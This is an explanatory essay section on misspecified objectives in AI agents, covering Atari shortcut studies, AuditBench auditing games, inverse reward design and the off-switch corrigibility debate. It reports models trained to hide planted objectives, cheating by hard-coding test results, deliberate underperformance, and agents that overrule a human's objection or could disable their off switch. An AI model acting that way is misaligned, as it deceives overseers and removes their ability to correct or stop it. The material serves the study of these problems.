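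Blüml and colleagues made more than 224 changes to over 33 Atari games by altering each game's memory while it ran. Most of the changes made the games easier. Earlier researchers had mostly made games harder, but an agent that fails at a harder game may just not be good enough to play it. In the changed version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, the cars stand still. In Kangaroo, the monkeys and falling coconuts that can kill the player are gone. To check that the games really were easier, the researchers had people practise 15 of the original games and then play a changed version of each. People improved on 13 of them, did slightly worse on one and clearly worse on Ms. Pacman, which had a new maze. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15.

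Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents have learned misaligned policies. The evidence for shortcuts is strong, but an agent can rely on a shortcut while pursuing the right goal. A Pong agent that loses track of the ball when the opponent stands still may have been trying to return it all along. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, went on playing skilfully and ended up somewhere else. Shah and colleagues' definition of a wrong goal requires the agent to act competently, so many of the Atari failures would not meet it. These experiments judged agents by the ordinary score of the game, so they could not have shown that the score itself was a bad objective.

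### Searching for a planted objective

Investigators testing a language model may not know what to change in the test to reveal its objective. In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden objective or habit, and others who don't know what it is try to find it. In the best-known game, run in 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and then to conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of investigators found the objective. One method introduced in the Anthropic study makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, since a model trained to conceal something as an assistant may reveal it when writing as somebody else. The outcome can depend on how much access investigators have to the model. In a later game, researchers who could only send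 prompts and read the replies were unable to identify models that were underperforming on purpose.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, then trained it further not to confess. One model promotes itself in its summaries, and another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator talked to each model, with or without an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

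| What the investigator had besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Replies from a copy of the model whose internal activity had been pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic tester with a standard list of scenarios | 30.9% |
| Many replies whose opening words the investigator's helper had chosen | 51.6% |
| Many messages that the model wrote as the user | 53.2% |
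| Many pieces of plain text that the model continued | 58.0% |

In the last three cases, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts. Without those prompts, the same techniques were no better than conversation alone, partly because the investigator often didn't use them. It never used text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

Tools that read the network's internal activity did less well overall, but sometimes helped. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts through conversation alone, and in 8 of 16 when it also had a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the network's activity into features that people can interpret. These features included AI governance and criticism of governments, which gave the investigator topics to ask about. Scaffolded text completion,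 the method in the last row of the table, succeeded 15 times.

The investigator missed a clue about another model, which cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder showed features related to the format of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned it from examples and had stronger training against confessing. In the hardest group, no tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

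It is hard to know which of these figures, if any, applies to a fault that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind may leave traces that make a behaviour unusually easy to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, describe the opposite problem, that planting a behaviour can make it harder to find by damaging the rest of the model. The damaged model may repeat itself or be unable to give reasons for its answers. In one set of models they examined, a simple tool for reading a network's activity worked better on models that had kept more of their general abilities. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones.

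A classifier scores each guess by comparing it with the behaviour the researchers planted. Some of the models also have odd habits from their original training, but an investigator who reports one of these scores nothing, even if a developer would want to know about it. Since all 56 models have a planted behaviour, the success rates don't show how often the investigator would report a problem in a sound model.

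An audit of this kind can reveal a learned goal or habit without showing that it is wrong. One planted behaviour is caring strongly about animals and withholding information from users who might harm them. Sheshadri and colleagues list it as a concern, but some developers might want a version of it. A developer who finds such a habit and did not intend it has a reason to look for what in the reward or training data produced it.

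### Situations nobody thought of

All these experiments are open to the objection that a test covers only the situations someone thought of. The agent in *CoinRun* had trained on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. A tester who drew another 100,000 levels from the same generator would have found nothing wrong. Zhao and colleagues concede that their own hidden tests are finite and can't certify that a program is correct.

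One reply is that tests needn't anticipate the exact failure. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, the agent learned to find coins anywhere after training with them scattered over only the rightmost fifth of the level. A little variation can therefore help a lot, but somebody still has to think of varying the coin's position.

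Another approach is to have a machine come up with the tests. One of the *AuditBench* models gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally. An investigator would be unlikely to pose as one of those researchers by chance. But when the model wrote messages as the user, the people it invented said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator didn't have to guess the condition. With this tool, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. This is the best answer to the objection so far, though it depends on training having left such a trace. The objection still applies when the machine works from a fixed list. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, and an investigator with its transcripts found the behaviour about animals in 37 of 64 attempts, compared with 60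 of 64 for an investigator who only talked to the models.

Developers can also remove opportunities for cheating instead of trying to predict them. Thaman found that simple changes to the test environment cut exploits by 87.7% without reducing the models' task success. But when Beigi and colleagues blocked some of the exploits in their programming tests, the models switched to ones that still worked.

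Random sampling avoids having to imagine situations at all. Suppose the vase robot's maker tries it in 300 homes picked at random from those of future customers. If the robot would break something in more than 1% of homes, the chance of 300 visits without a breakage is less than

$$0.99^{300}\approx 0.05$$

so a clean record is good evidence that breakages are rare. Nobody had to think of vases in advance. This covers homes like those in the sample, and not what happens after the maker starts selling to museums. It also requires someone to notice the damage. If the maker records only whether the boxes arrived and how long they took, the robot can break a vase in every home and still have a clean record.

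## Agents that ask whether the stated objective is right

A tester moves the vase or holds back a second score because the objective may be wrong. The vase robot doesn't account for this possibility, because its reward is its only standard of success. Some researchers propose agents that treat the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. Unlike the vase robot, such an agent can report in its explanation that it is uncertain whether its reward covers the current situation.

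### A reward written for another room

Designers write a reward with certain environments in mind and check that it produces good behaviour there. The reward is therefore good evidence of what they want in those environments, and poor evidence about anything those environments lacked. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turn this into a calculation. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward $R$ the better the behaviour it produces in the training environment $M$, judged by the intended objective:

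$$P(R\mid R^*,M)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,V^*(R,M)\big)$$

$V^*(R,M)$ is the average total reward, measured by $R^*$, that an agent pursuing $R$ would earn in $M$, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The agent knows $R$ and $M$, so it can use Bayes' rule to compute a probability for each possible $R^*$.

Suppose the vase robot initially assigns a 30% probability to the designer wanting a penalty of 20 for breaking a vase, and knows that the designer chose between a reward with that penalty and one without. If the training room had no vase, both rewards produce the same behaviour there, so the designer was equally likely to write either one, whether or not they object to broken vases. The robot's probability therefore stays at 30%.

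If a vase had stood on the short route in training, the missing penalty would be much stronger evidence that the designer doesn't care about vases. A designer who cares about them would get −14.5 from the reward without the penalty and 4 from the reward with it. With $\beta$ at 0.2, such a designer would leave the penalty out only 2.4% of the time, while one who doesn't care would leave it out 57% of the time. The robot's belief that vases matter would fall from 30% to just under 2%.

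A robot trained in the empty room could therefore explain that it took the long route because the short one breaks a vase, and that its reward was never meant for rooms with vases. The robot's doubt about its reward doesn't show that the reward is wrong, but a person who hears it knows what to check.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer considers only dirt, grass and a target, but the test maps also include 5% lava. Robots that inferred the intended reward entered the lava much less often than robots that took the stated reward literally. The method worked even when the robot had no feature for lava and saw each square as 50 raw numbers, because rewards that penalised lava-like readings fitted the training map as well as the designer's own reward. All the robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass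 or target, because it labelled some lava as target.

These robots planned around the lava without asking anyone about it. They sampled rewards that fitted the evidence and chose the path with the best worst-case result across the sample. The researchers concede that a robot that plans this way will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Its plan also depends on what it counts as zero reward. In early trials, the best choice was the average behaviour in training, which makes sense if the new map is much like the old one. The researchers expected follow-up questions to the designer to matter more in the long run.

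### When asking is worth it

Let $p$ be the probability that breaking the vase carries a penalty of 20. The short route is then worth $5.5-20p$ on average and the long route is worth 4, so the short route is better only when $p$ is below 0.075. Suppose the robot can ask the resident, who knows the answer, without any penalty for asking. It will take the short route if the resident doesn't mind the vase breaking and the long route otherwise, which is worth $5.5(1-p)+4p$ on average.

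| $p$ | Short route | Long route | Ask first | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 4 | 5.425 | 0.925 |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | 4 | 5.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.9 | −12.5 | 4 | 4.15 | 0.15 |
| 1 | −14.5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

At $p=0.3$, asking raises the expected total from 4 to 5.05. The original vase robot has $p=0$, so it gains nothing by asking and will never ask if doing so takes even a little time.

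Uncertainty has no effect without a chance to learn more. A robot with $p=0.3$ that can't ask anyone behaves exactly like a robot that is certain of a penalty of 6, the average of 20 and nothing. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, build on this point. In their game a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. Acting at once includes disabling the switch. If $U$ is the plan's value to the human, with being switched off counted as 0, and the human always decides correctly, the robot's gain from waiting is

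$$\Delta=\min\big\{\mathbb{E}[U\mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\ \mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\big\}$$

The first quantity is the gain from waiting compared with never acting, and the second is the gain from waiting compared with always acting. In the vase example, the long route takes the place of being switched off. $U$ is then 1.5 with probability 0.7 and −18.5 with probability 0.3, so the two quantities are 1.05 and 5.55. The smaller one matches the table. If the robot is certain about $U$, one of the two quantities is zero and the robot has no positive incentive to leave the switch alone.

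A robot that is certain of its objective will defer only to someone who never makes mistakes, but an uncertain robot can tolerate some errors. If the resident gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, asking at $p=0.3$ is worth $5.05-6.6e$, which beats the long route if the resident is wrong less than about 16% of the time. The paper's example of a human who shouldn't have the final say is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when human rationality is limited, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

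Designers can't just make a robot as uncertain as possible, though. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches its evidence, and that excess uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. A robot that stopped to ask about every cushion would avoid breaking vases but would be useless for moving boxes.

### When the user has the wrong picture

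Inverse reward design looks for a single reward that is right both in the training room and in the house. *Expectation Alignment*, by Mechergui and Sreedharan, argues that there may be no such reward. It starts from the user's expectations, each of which limits how often the agent should be in certain states, such as never being in a state where the vase is broken. The user writes a reward that would satisfy all the expectations if the world were as the user imagines it. The reward is misspecified if at least one optimal policy violates an expectation in the real world.

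In the paper's example, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, but the user has mixed them up. Any reward that the user would accept makes the robot press the switch the user believes is safe, which leads to the unsafe state. This proves the theorem that sometimes no reward is right in both the user's model of the world and the robot's. The example works only if the reward is for pressing a switch, because a reward for reaching the safe state would be right in both models. Designers can therefore avoid some of these problems by rewarding outcomes.

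Since the reward may not carry over, the algorithm tries to recover the expectations behind it. It finds the states that every optimal policy would visit in the user's mental model, which the user may want the robot to reach, and the states that no optimal policy would visit, which the user may want it to avoid. Then it looks for a real plan that visits the first set and avoids the second. If there isn't one, it asks the user about the states that prevent it.

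Suppose the designer imagines the vase on a high shelf. In that imagined room, the best plan always crosses the carpet and never breaks a vase. In the real room the robot can't do both, so it asks whether it has to cross the carpet or whether it has to keep the vase intact. It may also have to ask whether it can use the long route, which the best plan in the imagined room never takes. The robot brings up the vase, so the designer doesn't have to think of it first.

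On five kinds of grid world, the algorithm averaged between 1.4 and 14.25 questions per problem, with the highest average on a grid of 121 squares. An adapted version of inverse reward design, which couldn't ask questions, violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. This is a weak test of the original method, because the adaptation left out the original's inference over possible rewards. Unlike a real robot, the new algorithm also had an exact model of how the user pictured the world and simulated users who always answered correctly.

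An agent that asks about its objective has to ask specific questions. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, consider a robot making tea for a user who wants good tea leaves but doesn't mention them. They argue that asking "are you sure this is all you need?" is bound to fail, because what the user leaves out reflects how they picture the task. People don't think to specify that tea needs water, for example. The robot instead studies a plan the user has suggested, which involves climbing a ladder to fetch the good leaves. It can't climb ladders, but it can work out what would be true at the end of the plan and ask which of those things matter. The user can then tell it that the quality of the leaves matters but the position of the ladder doesn't.

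### What people forgot to demonstrate

Many robots learn their objective from demonstrations and have no written reward to question. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu look in the demonstrations for signs that the person neglected something. Someone who shows a robot arm how to carry coffee may keep the cup upright every time but move it past a laptop at widely varying distances. Either they don't care how close the cup gets to the laptop, or they do care but were concentrating on keeping the cup upright.

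To decide what counts as a lot of variation, the method simulates demonstrators who attend to a feature and demonstrators who ignore it. It then finds the set of neglected features that best explains the variation in the real demonstrations. The robot says it is uncertain about, for example, how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind. It uses the new demonstrations mainly to learn about that feature, and the old ones to learn about the rest.

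Twelve people tried this with a Franka robot arm. The researchers told them all four goals at the start and again before each condition: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, stay away from the laptop and stay away from people. On a scale where 1 is the full range of scores among the test paths, the learned reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the neglected feature. It got worse by 0.018 when the robot asked for demonstrations without guidance, and by 0.016 when people first watched the robot's current behaviour.

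These effects are small and depend heavily on how the robot weighted the demonstrations. Without the weighting, demonstrations given after an explanation made the reward worse by 0.017. When the robot used the weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. The weighting requires information about what the person was attending to, so stating the robot's uncertainty may help mainly by providing the information it needs to interpret the person's response. Stating the uncertainty also changed what people did. Those who had only watched the robot often misjudged which feature it had neglected, even though they knew all four goals.

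Merker and colleagues made the robot name the correct feature every time, so the study doesn't show how well the robot would detect neglected features in real people's demonstrations. It also doesn't show whether the question would remind anyone of a forgotten goal, since the researchers had just reminded participants of all four.

### Repairing a reward with comparisons

A designer can also allow a stated reward to be corrected without making the agent uncertain about it. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) keep the designer's reward and learn a correction $g$ to add to it. In each round, they train a policy on the corrected reward, and a person chooses between its behaviour and that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. They then adjust $g$ to fit the choice. When the person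 disagrees with the original reward, the method is biased towards lowering the score of the rejected behaviour and leaving the other score unchanged, on the assumption that most reward hacking comes from scores that are too high.

The vase robot's reward puts the short route 1.5 ahead. Under the usual model of such choices, it predicts that a person will prefer the long route with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{1.5}}\approx 0.18$$

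If the resident picks the long route every time, the method lowers the score of the short one. A correction of −4.5 raises the predicted probability of that choice to 95%. But these comparisons don't show which part of the short route the resident objects to. The method might apply the correction to the carpet, and the robot would then avoid carpets everywhere and keep breaking vases on bare floors. The resident would have to compare routes in several rooms to prevent this.

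The researchers tested the method in four simulated environments, including versions of Pan and colleagues' traffic and diabetes tasks. It matched or beat every other method that learned or repaired a reward from preferences, usually with fewer comparisons, and did so even when the reference policy acted at random. However, all the preferences came from a simulated judge that used the true reward, so they could reflect everything that mattered. In the diabetes task, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually worsened performance, so a reward that agrees with the current comparisons may still need more comparisons later.

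### What the robot has to assume

If the training room had no vase, inference doesn't change the robot's belief about vases, so the 30% in the vase example comes entirely from the prior, the probabilities the robot starts with. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) likewise takes a prior over the intended reward as given. A designer who forgot about vases won't enter 30% for them. They might instead tell the robot that anything absent from training could carry a penalty, which covers vases without naming them but makes the robot ask many more questions.

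The robot also needs a way to represent what it is unsure about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if Lavaland encoded terrain as colour values, probably none of the rewards their robot considers would come close to the true one. Merker and colleagues have a language model discard irrelevant features before the robot looks for neglected ones. They instruct the model to mark a feature as unnecessary if its importance is unclear, so the robot never asks about some of the features it most needs to ask about.

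The agent's conclusion also depends on what it assumes about people. In the example with a vase in the training room, the robot became 98% sure that vases don't matter because it assumed that the designer had seen the vase break and accepted it. But a designer who was watching the boxes and missed the vase would have written the same reward.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies robots that are wrong about which options a person considered. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. The robot thinks they compared it with a cheaper, larger pack, and concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In simulations of various such mistakes, the median loss was zero. But in the worst category the average loss was about 2.1 and the largest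 was 24.7, in a game where reaching the goal earned 2. In the worst of these cases, the person had picked the worst of the options the robot thought they had considered, so the robot inferred the opposite of what they wanted.

A robot can detect some of these errors. If a person does something the robot's assumptions rule out, the robot can infer that those assumptions are wrong and act cautiously. Subtler errors produce no such contradiction, and Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even very mild errors can badly distort the inferred reward.

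### The same argument one level up

An agent that infers its objective still has a fixed prior and a fixed rule for learning from people. If it explains that it didn't ask about the vase because $p$ was only 0.001, the explanation takes both as given, so the argument about $R$ applies to them too. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* makes this objection about an AI whose utility function depends on its programmers. The formula for that dependence may be wrong, so the programmers need to be able to observe and correct the AI's behaviour, whatever the formula implies.

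Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the dispute between Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, which pressed this kind of objection, and Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which favours agents that are uncertain about their objective. Its example is an AI built to serve human preferences that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but isn't sure which colour that is. The AI has a reason to ask people about the colour, but their answer wouldn't stop it from making the paperclips.

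The critics also point out that an uncertain agent defers only while it expects to learn something. Suppose the vase robot starts at $p=0.3$ and assumes that people give the wrong answer one time in twenty, independently each time. Two people tell it that breaking the vase is fine, and then the resident tells it to stop. Each answer changes the odds by a factor of 19, so the odds that the vase matters are now

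$$\frac{0.3}{0.7}\times\frac{1}{19}\times\frac{1}{19}\times 19\approx 0.023$$

This probability is about 0.022, well below 0.075, so the robot attributes the objection to error and takes the short route. If the first two people were thinking of a cheap plastic vase, their mistakes weren't independent, and the robot has overruled the only person who was right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their off-switch game. A robot that can learn about its objective in other ways may have reason to disable the switch, learn what it can and then decide for itself.

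Defenders of the approach reply that a helpful agent should behave this way if its conclusions are sound. The car should keep driving when the toddler presses the button. An agent that always yielded to objections, however much it had learned, would act on people's mistakes as readily as on their wishes. On this view, the fault in the vase example is the assumption of independent errors, and the remedy is a better model of people.

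The critics answer that an off switch is supposed to protect people when the model is wrong, so a switch that works only when the model is right gives them very little protection. They are right that uncertainty can't be the final safeguard, because the agent applies it using the same assumptions that may be wrong.

Specifying a robot's uncertainty about its objective can still be much easier than specifying the objective correctly. The designer of the original robot had to think of vases and give them a penalty above 1.5. If asking a question takes time worth 0.1 to the robot, an uncertain robot will ask the resident as soon as $p$, the chance that people mind when things break, is above about half a percent. A designer who would never have listed vases might easily set $p$ that high. The robot still has to be able to tell that something will break, and someone has to be home to answer.
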